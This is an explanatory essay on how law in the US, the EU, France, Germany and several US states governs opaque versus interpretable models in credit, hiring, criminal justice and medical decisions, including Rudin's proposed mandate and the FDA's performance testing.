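Even for a simple scorecard, it can be unclear which reason is the main one. Suppose a lender awards 0 to 10 points each for income and credit history, and counts income twice:

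score = 2 × income points + history points

The lender requires a score of 22. It refuses an applicant who scores a total of 8, including 3 points for income and 2 for history. To find the main reason, the lender can compare the applicant with other people and see which factor has the largest shortfall in points, but the result depends on which people it chooses.

| Comparison group | Average points (income, history) | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on history | Main reason |
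|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5, 8 | 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | History |
| Applicants who barely passed | 8, 7 | 2 × (8 − 3) = 10 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Income |

The commentary allows both comparisons. One approved method identifies the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The two approved methods need not give the same results, and in this case they differ.

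With only two factors, the lender would probably name both. But a lender that uses 20 factors and names only four could change which ones the applicant sees by changing the comparison group. Both calculations are exact, so the disagreement is not caused by the model being hard to read.

The choice of comparison matters to an applicant who plans to reapply. A perfect credit history would raise this applicant's score only to 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, which still fails. A perfect income score would raise it to 2 × 10 + 2 = 22, which is just enough to pass. An applicant told that history was the main reason could spend years repairing it and be refused again. The comparison with all applicants is a poor guide here because the average applicant, with a score of 18, would also have failed. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed better shows what it takes to pass, but lenders may use either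 method.

Both approved methods also require a separate score for each factor, which a scorecard provides. The second lender's several hundred decision trees have no such score for debt, because its effect may depend on whether the applicant also missed a payment. The lender has to construct one, usually with a feature attribution method. The reliability of these attribution methods is disputed, and the commentary's standard of "substantially similar" results is hard to apply to them because the factor averages that would serve as the benchmark don't exist.

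The third lender, which offers a counterfactual explanation, may find it harder to comply in the United States than in Europe, where the Court of Justice has accepted such explanations. Regulation B requires the lender to name the principal reasons for its decision, but a counterfactual identifies only one set of changes that would have led to approval. If low income was a principal reason, a counterfactual about debt and savings would omit it.

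### The 2022 circular and the choice of model

The CFPB at first took a relaxed view of machine learning. Consumer Compliance Outlook describes a blog post in which the bureau called the flexibility of Regulation B compatible with AI. Lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and they can give reasons that aren't on the official sample forms. This helps a lender whose reasons might puzzle the applicant, but only if the lender knows which variables mattered.

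The CFPB addressed those lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the circular, the duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, whatever technology the lender uses, and the reasons must be specific and accurate. A lender therefore may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify accurate reasons for its decisions. Not understanding its own model is no defense for a lender that fails to comply.

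In an endnote, the bureau said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The second lender would therefore have needed some evidence that its feature attribution reflected what the trees computed. The circular didn't specify what evidence would be enough, or how accurate the approximation had to be.

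The CFPB's position is the closest that US federal credit regulation has come to restricting black boxes as such, but it differs from an interpretable-model mandate. A mandate depends on whether a readable model performs as well as the black box, whereas the CFPB asked only whether the lender could give accurate reasons. A lender could therefore have kept a black box that a scorecard matched, provided it had validated explanations. Without them, it would have had to give up the black box even if no other model predicted defaults as well.

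The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and lenders often tick boxes on them. The bureau warned that a lender does not comply by ticking the nearest box if the real reason was something else. If a model marks an applicant down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be an unlawful answer, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

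That example had some basis in practice. The bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. The bureau also reasoned that specific wording matters more when a lender uses unusual data. Since the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor relates to the decision, the factor's name may be the only explanation the applicant gets.

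### What survived the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The statute and the notice rule did not change. According to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, the circulars were general statements of policy addressed to the authorities that enforce consumer financial law, and did not themselves impose legal requirements on outside parties such as lenders.

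Most of what the circulars said can therefore still be argued from the act, the regulation and the commentary. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, and the regulation's notes on the sample forms still rule out ticking the closest box. A court could repeat each step of the 2022 argument without citing the circular. The duty to validate a post-hoc explanation has weaker support, because neither the act nor the regulation mentions validation. It still seems a fair inference, since a lender that has never checked its explanations can hardly know that they are accurate.

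The practical loss is probably larger than the legal one. In 2023, lenders had a written warning from their main federal consumer regulator that it was illegal to use a model whose decisions could not be explained, but now they have to infer this from a commentary largely written with scorecards in mind. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can also enforce the notice rule, and bank supervisors may ask how a lender validated its model. But applicants can rarely tell when a plausible reason is false, so the accuracy requirement may have little effect unless an authority inspects lenders.

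### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Notices about single decisions can't show that a model rejects applicants from one group far more often than those from another. To address such patterns, US credit law relied on disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could be liable for the effects of a practice even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

This "effects test", which Regulation B referred to from 1977, worked in stages. Suppose that a scorecard awards points for a long credit history. The rule looks neutral, but it disproportionately excludes people of one national origin, a protected group, because many of them arrived recently. The lender could answer that the rule meets a legitimate business need, because length of history helps to predict who will repay. That defence would fail if the lender could reasonably have met the same need equally well by means with less unequal effects,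 such as different inputs. Like an interpretable-model mandate, this last stage requires an organisation to give up a harmful method if a less harmful one serves its purpose equally well.

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test from Regulation B. The amended regulation, in force since July 21, states that ECOA does not provide for it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sets out the old and new wording. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and made it much harder for commercial lenders to run credit programmes for disadvantaged groups,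 but it did not change the adverse action notice requirement.

A loan officer who uses postcodes to keep out Black applicants would still break the amended rule. But a model can learn from past loans that some combination of inputs predicts default, and that combination may also track race even if nobody intended this. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, argues that such models can "bake in" earlier discrimination. The exception for intentional proxies will probably catch few such models, because intent is harder to prove the less a lender knows about what its model has learned.

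The lawsuit is mostly about how to read ECOA. The CFPB concluded that the act's words are best read as covering only intentional discrimination, and that it therefore didn't need to consider the act's purpose. The plaintiffs reply that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) when it recognised disparate impact in employment. They add that the Senate cited *Griggs* when it expanded ECOA in 1976, that eight federal bodies accepted disparate-impact claims under the act in 1994, and that bills to limit the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

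The history favours the plaintiffs more than the text does. They rely on words from the Court's opinion in *Griggs*, not from the employment statute the Court was interpreting. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a consumer finance law blog, ECOA lacks the usual language for disparate impact, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB if the case gets that far.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs challenged the rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so it took effect on schedule. Both sides have agreed to have the case decided on written motions, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, so a decision is some way off. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and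 an association of Massachusetts community developers filed in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29.

The rule may already have changed what lenders do. Two of the plaintiffs in Washington, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis, and SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. They report losing work as lenders cut back in response to the rule. They have an interest in saying so, but the report is plausible, since lenders have less reason to spend money looking for effects that the CFPB no longer treats as unlawful.

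Disparate-impact claims remain possible under other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing-related loans, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. A person refused a car loan or a credit card may therefore depend on state law. A claimant could also argue in court that the CFPB has misread ECOA, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

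### Colorado: from reasons to descriptions

Federal law requires less explanation for decisions outside credit. The CFPB noted in 2023 that employers, landlords and insurers also owe notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but only when they act on a consumer report. An employer that rejects someone because of its own ranking software does not owe this notice.

Colorado tried to fill that gap in 2024 with a broad act, Senate Bill 24-205. It required deployers of high-risk AI systems to give people the principal reasons for an adverse consequential decision, including how much and in what way the system contributed. It also required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and made deployers run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

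Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has replaced that act. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it covers decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new act drops the duty to state the principal reasons, the general duty of care, and the risk programmes and impact assessments. The remaining provisions are mostly notice requirements and rights to have a decision reviewed.

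The act still applies broadly, to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though it has large exemptions for insurers and health organisations that other laws regulate. It doesn't list bail, sentencing or parole, so a tool like COMPAS appears to fall outside it. It covers a system if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act would therefore cover the employer in the earlier example, whose recruiter read only the top 20 of 200 ranked files.

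The applicant ranked 150th would automatically receive a notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to request more information. On request, the employer must supply the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, so far as the developer has passed these on. The applicant would still not learn why the software ranked them 150th. A truthful notice could read: "We did not select you for interview. We used a ranking system to decide which applications to read first."

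The applicant can also ask to correct wrong personal data, though not a prediction or a score, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not simply default to that output.

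Under the act, someone must therefore know the principal factors behind a decision, but the employer need not disclose them to the person affected. Deployers have a modest reason to avoid models whose factors nobody can identify, since they could not offer a proper review of such a model's decisions. But the act sets no test for the accuracy of the reviewer's list of factors, and a developer can supply the list without revealing code, weights or other trade secrets.

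Colorado protects trade secrets more strongly than Europe does. A deployer that withholds a trade secret only has to tell the affected person that it has withheld something, and doesn't have to submit the secret to an authority or court as it would under the GDPR.

A creditor that sends the federal adverse action notice doesn't have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one also contains what Colorado requires. The creditor can meet part of that requirement by adding a short statement that an automated system materially influenced the decision. A refused borrower in Colorado will therefore receive specific reasons under federal law, while a rejected job applicant may receive only a description of the process.

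Only the attorney general can enforce the act. It gives people no new right to sue, but existing discrimination laws still apply. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Although the act covers hiring, housing and lending across the whole state, the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

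The attorney general must adopt rules on the notices by January 1, 2027, according to the legislature's summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act allows these rules to set standards for describing a system's role and to explain how the state notices fit with federal ones. A demanding standard could bring the descriptions closer to reasons. Restoring the full duty to state principal reasons through rules would be harder, because the legislature considered that duty and removed it.

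### California: information about the logic

California's approach is closer to the GDPR's. Its privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that give businesses already using automated decision-making technology until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by having a person decide, if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

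Where California's regulations apply, people can ask how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. Neither state requires an interpretable model, but this right is closer to an explanation than anything Colorado guarantees to a rejected job applicant. However, an employer whose recruiter makes a real decision with the help of a ranking would have to give notice in Colorado, while California's regulations may require nothing.

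## Requiring an interpretable model where one performs as well

The duties in Europe and the United States mostly let an organisation use any model whose decisions it can explain. Rudin would regulate the choice of model instead. The case for this has five premises, some much stronger than others: explanation duties don't guarantee accurate explanations, no separate explanation can match a black box on every input, an interpretable model is its own explanation, it is often just as accurate, and sellers won't give up opacity unless they are forced to.

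### Why explaining the black box may not be enough

Rudin's complaint that explanation duties do not require accurate explanations is now the most dated part of her argument. She made it in 2018, before the Court of Justice read an accuracy requirement into the GDPR, and US lenders already had to meet one. But neither legal system gives people much help in detecting a false reason, so the complaint now works better as a criticism of enforcement than of what the law requires.

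The premise about fidelity rests partly on logic. If a separate explanation reproduced everything a black box computes, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simple enough to read must therefore be wrong in some cases. Suppose a lender uses a model made of several hundred decision trees and explains it with a short list of rules that gives the same answer as the model for 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, the rules explain a decision the lender did not make. Rudin concludes that if people can't tell whether an explanation is correct, they can't know whether to trust the explanation or the black box.

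That conclusion is too strong for this kind of error, because the lender can run both models on an applicant's file and see whether they agree. It is harder to detect an imitation that reaches the same answer from different inputs, such as one that cites race to explain a recidivism model that never used it. The logical argument applies better to imitations of a whole model than to counterfactuals. A statement that $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings would have led to approval can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything else the model does.

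Rudin's other objection is that explanations leave things out. The clearest example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a neural network's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which part of the picture mattered, but not what the network did with it. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem. Similarly, an applicant who learns that debts accounted for 50% of a refusal doesn't learn how the model used them. Rudin would call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because "explanation" implies more than they contain. Organisations that rely on them also have to check two models for faults, the original and the one that explains it.

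An interpretable model avoids these problems because its explanation is its calculation. One of Rudin's examples is a scoring system that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release from prison. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and the points. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The published table of risks follows the formula

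risk of arrest = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%. A defence lawyer could check this in a minute and see that age accounts for the whole difference.

This is the strongest premise, at least for short models. It is weaker for the image networks that Rudin also counts as interpretable. Such a network does classify a bird by adding up its similarities to stored examples, but few people could follow the part of the network that computes those similarities.

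### Accuracy and profit

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of missed payments. After working on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not found a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box, but allowed that one might exist. The proposed mandate does not require the claim to be true everywhere, because an organisation may keep a black box that performs better. The mandate would change less if such cases were common.

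Rudin gives several reasons why organisations don't already use interpretable models, even if they are often as good. They take more expert time to build, the computations can be very hard, and universities train researchers in deep learning instead. She expects better software and training to overcome most of these obstacles, and argues that for serious decisions the extra work costs less than a flawed model.

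Profit is the one obstacle to interpretable models that Rudin sees no way around except through policy. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers were able to copy the model onto an index card. The four-line rule list from Broward County is free and about as accurate there as COMPAS, but US courts kept adopting proprietary tools.

The argument fits vendors who sell scores to courts, since neither the vendor nor the court is harmed by an excessive sentence. It applies less well to a bank that builds its own model. The bank earns money from loans, not predictions, and loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to look for mistakes. But when it wrongly refuses someone, it loses only the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose a home. Even a well-run bank may therefore spend too little on finding wrongful refusals.

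### The two proposals

Rudin offers both proposals as possibilities to consider. Under the interpretable-model mandate, "no black box should be deployed" for certain high-stakes decisions if there is an interpretable model "with the same level of performance". Authorities could hold organisations that make and sell black boxes accountable if an equally accurate transparent model exists. Rudin suggests that selling a black box could then count as a form of false advertising. Sellers would therefore have to find out whether an interpretable model could perform as well.

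The reporting rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable modelling methods. Suppose that a lender's decision trees predict correctly for 82% of borrowers. The two rules would have these effects:

| What the lender knows about scorecards | Interpretable-model mandate | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A scorecard also reaches 82% | The lender must give up the trees | The lender may keep the trees but must report both figures |
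| The best scorecard reaches 80% | The lender may keep the trees | The lender may keep the trees but must report both figures |
| Nothing, because it never tried one | The lender breaks the rule if an equally accurate scorecard exists | The lender breaks the rule |

Rudin thinks the weaker rule might have a similar effect. Buyers and regulators could judge whether two percentage points were worth the loss of readability, and the lender would have to use interpretable methods carefully or risk criticism. That risk depends on whether outsiders can recognise a careless attempt. Researchers could do so for recidivism in Broward County, where the data are public, but rarely for a bank's loan records.

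Rudin also acknowledges that the mandate won't solve every problem, although it could at least stop companies from selling black-box recidivism models, and possibly credit scoring models. If lawmakers applied it too broadly, it could reduce industry's participation where machine learning might benefit society. Rudin concedes, for example, that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air quality technology if it had been required to make its models transparent. Her definition of interpretability is also broad and varies by field, so companies can meet the mandate more easily, but it is harder for lawmakers to draft.

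Neither proposal would guarantee a good model. The four-line rule list has faults but would satisfy the mandate, and someone would still need the power to stop the list's use.

### Paying for a model once

Because a mandate would take away much of the income from secret models, Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum to build an interpretable model and release it to the public. They could not collect annual licence fees. Rudin expects the work to appeal to academics and charitable foundations because the models would serve the public good.

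The change would reward developers for building a model rather than keeping it secret. It would suit courts and prisons best. A state that now pays for a licence could commission a scoring system, publish it and let every county use it. The points would need revising when patterns of crime or policing changed, and someone would have to pay for that, but the work could be commissioned in the same way.

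The scheme would be harder to apply to private lending. A bank has little reason to pay for a model that its competitors will get for free. An industry association or a government could pay, but whoever built the model would still need the banks' private data.

### A right for criminal defendants

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, and Rudin propose a stricter rule for criminal cases in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They argue that all lawyers, judges and jurors should be able to fully understand any AI in a case, and that the government must justify every departure from that norm. The presumption, in their view, should favour "glass boxes", their term for interpretable models, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. They don't accept that criminal courts should necessarily use AI at all.

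The presumption differs from the 2018 mandate mostly in who has to prove what. Suppose a prosecutor relies on a black box that is slightly more accurate than any interpretable model. The mandate would allow it, because no interpretable model performs as well. Under the presumption, the government would still have to show why a small gain in accuracy justified using something the defendant could not examine. Placing this burden on the government seems natural in criminal law, where the state already has to prove its case.

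Their argument extends beyond risk scores to software that analyses evidence. In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Garrett and Rudin (2023) called for court rulings and legislation to protect a right to interpretable forensic AI. They based the government's burden on defendants' constitutional rights and on public safety, since a mistake can also leave the real offender free. They also made the case against black boxes in criminal justice to the federal government, in *Letter to White House*. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025) summarised their position as a call for national and local regulation.

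Requiring every juror to understand a method fully is a very demanding standard. Jurors could follow the five-item scoring system above, but they already depend on experts to interpret the science of mixed DNA samples, whatever software the laboratory uses. A court would probably have to settle for a method that a defence expert can check completely and explain truthfully to a jury.

### Three rules that come close

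A French ruling, an EU ruling and an Idaho statute restrict opaque models more directly than ordinary explanation duties do, but none of them compares a black box with an interpretable alternative.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it forbids | Could an organisation use a complicated model that is public and doesn't change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | Decisions about individuals that a public authority bases solely on an algorithm | Secret algorithms, and algorithms that revise their own rules without approval | Only if the authority can explain each decision in detail |
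| EU passenger-records ruling, 2022 | Screening of air passengers against pre-determined criteria | Systems that change their criteria or weights without human review | Perhaps, though much of the Court's reasoning counts against it |
| Idaho, 2019 | Risk tools for bail and pretrial release | Secrecy | Yes |
| Rudin's mandate | Certain high-stakes decisions | Black boxes that an interpretable model can match | Only if no interpretable model performs as well |

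#### France: the authority must control its algorithm

The French case concerned a law that let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, so the authority would not know which rules had produced a decision. On June 12, 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld the law but read strict conditions into it (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018).

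The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe its main characteristics. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it must not base a decision solely on that algorithm. The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. People must also be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal must not rely on the algorithm alone.

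The Council added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm was applied to the person. Marolleau (2018), a Paris lawyer, translates this as a duty to "master the algorithm process and its developments". The authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

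A benefits office that trained several hundred decision trees once, approved them and never changed them would comply with the rule on self-revision. It might still fail the duty to explain, because a list of percentages is hardly a detailed account of how the trees produced a claimant's result. This French duty is stricter than Rudin's mandate in that it would apply even if the trees outperformed every scorecard. But the office could avoid it by having an official take a real part in each decision.

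#### The EU: no self-learning systems for passenger screening

The EU ruling, *Ligue des droits humains*, concerned a directive under which airlines send passenger records to national police units. The units compare the records with databases and "pre-determined" criteria to look for signs of terrorism or serious crime. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the units may not use machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

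The Court relied partly on the wording, because criteria that a system rewrites as it runs are not pre-determined. It was also concerned about opacity. In *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, Biltgen (2024), a judge at the Court, quotes its concern about "the opacity which characterises the way in which artificial intelligence technology works". If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. Biltgen also notes that about five out of six people the automated screening flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

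The ban applies even though an official must check each match before the unit passes it on. Human review therefore doesn't make a self-learning system acceptable here, although it could under the French rule. The authorities must also make the criteria and programs understandable to passengers. If a case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

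Both the French and EU bans are explicitly about self-learning, which is different from complexity. Most neural networks and collections of decision trees learn from past cases and then stay the same until someone retrains them. A scorecard that recalculated its points every night without anyone's approval would be self-learning, even though anybody could read it. The EU Court's concern about opacity would cover a complicated model that never changes, but its express prohibition doesn't. The ruling also interprets one directive on passenger data, so it does not directly bind lenders or employers.

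#### Idaho: no secrecy in bail tools

*Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), a section of the Idaho Code, lets the public inspect, audit and test all the data and documents that a builder used to make or validate a tool. When a court has considered a risk score, the defendant may review every calculation and all the data behind it. Builders and users cannot rely on trade secrets to block disclosure of the building and validation materials in a lawsuit. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), from the US privacy group EPIC, describes the law as the first of its kind in any state.

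The legislator who drafted the original bill explains in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected groups before anyone used it. The enacted section has no such requirement.

Idaho's law achieves about as much as a mandate would when a model is simple but its owner keeps it secret. If a court used COMPAS for bail, the defendant could obtain the weights. The law achieves much less for a complicated model. A defendant could receive a complete and accurate printout of several hundred decision trees, but it would be of little use without an expert. The law also doesn't cover sentencing or parole.

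### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the 2023 case on credit scores, has since adopted an interpretable model without a mandate. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported on March 17 that consumers could see the criteria behind the new score and calculate it themselves. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) explains that SCHUFA previously used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries. The new model uses 12 criteria and produces one score.

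SCHUFA now shows consumers and companies the same score. BIIA (2025) notes that the "basic score" it used to give consumers was not the one it showed to businesses. SCHUFA advertises the new score as the first completely transparent one in the world. Its old scores were black boxes largely because the formula was secret. They relied on standard methods such as logistic regression, but Germany's highest civil court protected the formula as a trade secret in 2014. The old system used more than 250 criteria, so it would have been hard to follow even if SCHUFA had published it.

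The switch was only partly voluntary. According to Blasek, SCHUFA dates its transparency programme to 2022, before the Court of Justice ruled against the company, and traces the idea to a 2018 report by an official consumer advisory council. But Blasek also cites the two European judgments on credit scoring, demands from data protection authorities, and a 2024 bill that would have made credit bureaus disclose how they weighted their most important criteria. The bill lapsed, but Blasek considered its direction inevitable and thought SCHUFA had to change course.

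Deutscher Bundestag's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), a government answer to members of parliament, records that the Bundestag passed a new law on scoring on April 17, 2026, a month after the launch. The law restricts the data that scores may use and sets transparency duties. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from the federation of German consumer organisations, says the law takes effect in November 2026.

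The law required, or was about to require, SCHUFA to explain its scores properly, which is much easier with a simple model, although it didn't require SCHUFA to use one. Blasek quotes the chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, as saying that SCHUFA does without complex AI models because they would make scores harder to explain. A demanding explanation duty can therefore push a company towards an interpretable model without any test of whether it performs as well as a complex one. But SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism, and a little-known vendor of hiring software might not feel the same pressure.

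The new score has not ended the complaints. vzbv examined cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. It selected striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. Several people said that their rating had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed, and that SCHUFA replied only in general terms. One had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of 695. Part of the confusion comes from the old system, because people never knew how SCHUFA calculated the earlier score and so can't work out what changed.

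Other people objected specifically to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or not having had a credit card for many years. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated young people's typically short histories as signs of risk. Blasek notes that the new model no longer uses a person's age or address, but the length of someone's credit history depends on age. Because the criteria are public, people can now make that argument without guessing at the formula.

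SCHUFA still doesn't have to convince consumers that the points are fair. Blasek asks why opening three accounts or cards within 28 days should count differently from opening them within three months. If SCHUFA answers only that its statistics support the difference, Blasek suggests, consumers may have moved from one black box to another.

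## Regulating tested performance instead of understanding

People can now calculate their own SCHUFA score, but that doesn't tell them how well the score predicts who will repay. A rival approach to regulation, with most of its support in medicine, would let an organisation use a model that nobody understands, provided that good tests show it works.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. Because patients got better, doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century while researchers were unsure why it helped.

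Plausible explanations, however, have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for many years because they believed that removing more breast tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Researchers expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but they stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

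Defenders of performance testing add that the alternative to a black box is often a doctor, whose judgement can be just as opaque. An experienced doctor allows for a patient's age and other illnesses without being able to state the rule, and may afterwards give a reason that played no part in the decision. A less accurate model misses more diagnoses and leads to more unnecessary tests, so a general preference for readable models would harm patients unless it brought a large enough benefit to compensate.

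These defenders still want strict rules. A regulator would approve each model for a specific task, much as it approves a drug for a specific condition. Before hospitals used the model, researchers would compare it with current care in a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of relying on old records. They would then keep checking it as conditions changed.

However, the comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a model's success in one hospital is weaker evidence that it will succeed in another. Aspirin works in much the same way in every hospital because it acts on human bodies, while a model may depend on the practices of the hospital whose records it was trained on. Other critics reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the model and interpret its output correctly, so a readable model that is slightly less accurate could do more good.

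### Two responses to unreliable explanations

Some of the strongest support for performance testing comes from people who share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations. They conclude that regulators should test black-box models, whereas Rudin wants organisations to replace them.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current methods can explain a decision about an individual patient. A saliency map, for example, shows which part of a lung influenced the model's output but not what the model detected there, so a doctor may assume it detected whatever the doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation, including tests on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explainability.

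The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems to find flaws and biases. An auditor who sees a strange explanation can run more tests, but a doctor with a patient in the room has to decide what to do.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that simple explanations of a model's outputs create false confidence, which they call "ersatz understanding". They also argue that allowing only models that a simple explanation could match reasonably well would exclude the models that are hardest to imitate, which may be the most accurate ones in image recognition and genetics. They want regulators to examine how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, using well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Testing with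 those users matters because a good model can still produce bad results if doctors ignore it or trust it too much.

They object to mandatory explanations of black boxes, not to interpretable models. They accept that complex models may have little advantage on structured data such as patient records, which is close to Rudin's claim, so the disagreement is mostly about images, signals and genes.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms and defends explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. That distinction makes sense only if doctors can catch a model's mistakes, which needs to be tested in experiments.

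### What medical device regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic and treatment software as medical devices. A manufacturer usually brings a device to market through the 510(k) route, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

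In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, FDA (2025) acknowledges that many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any plausible biological mechanism. The agency doesn't respond by asking for interpretable models. It recommends that manufacturers:

- describe the device's users, setting and place in the clinical workflow
- show that it performs as intended, using test data kept apart from the data used to develop it
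- check its performance for different groups of patients
- plan how to monitor it after sale

Monitoring matters because of data drift, a change in the incoming data that can make a model less accurate without its users noticing. A hospital's new scanner could cause such a change, for example. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model, then make those changes without a new application. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

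The evidence for AI devices is often weaker than the comparison with drugs suggests. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most of these devices had come through the 510(k) route, usually without clinical trials. Clearance without a trial doesn't support the argument that a black box is acceptable because trials have proved it works.

The FDA is also still working out how to monitor AI devices. In September 2025 it asked for advice on how to measure their performance in real use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association told the agency that gaps remain and wanted incident reports to capture problems specific to AI. The FDA put finishing the 2025 draft on its secondary list for fiscal 2026, and AI guidance is among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA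 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

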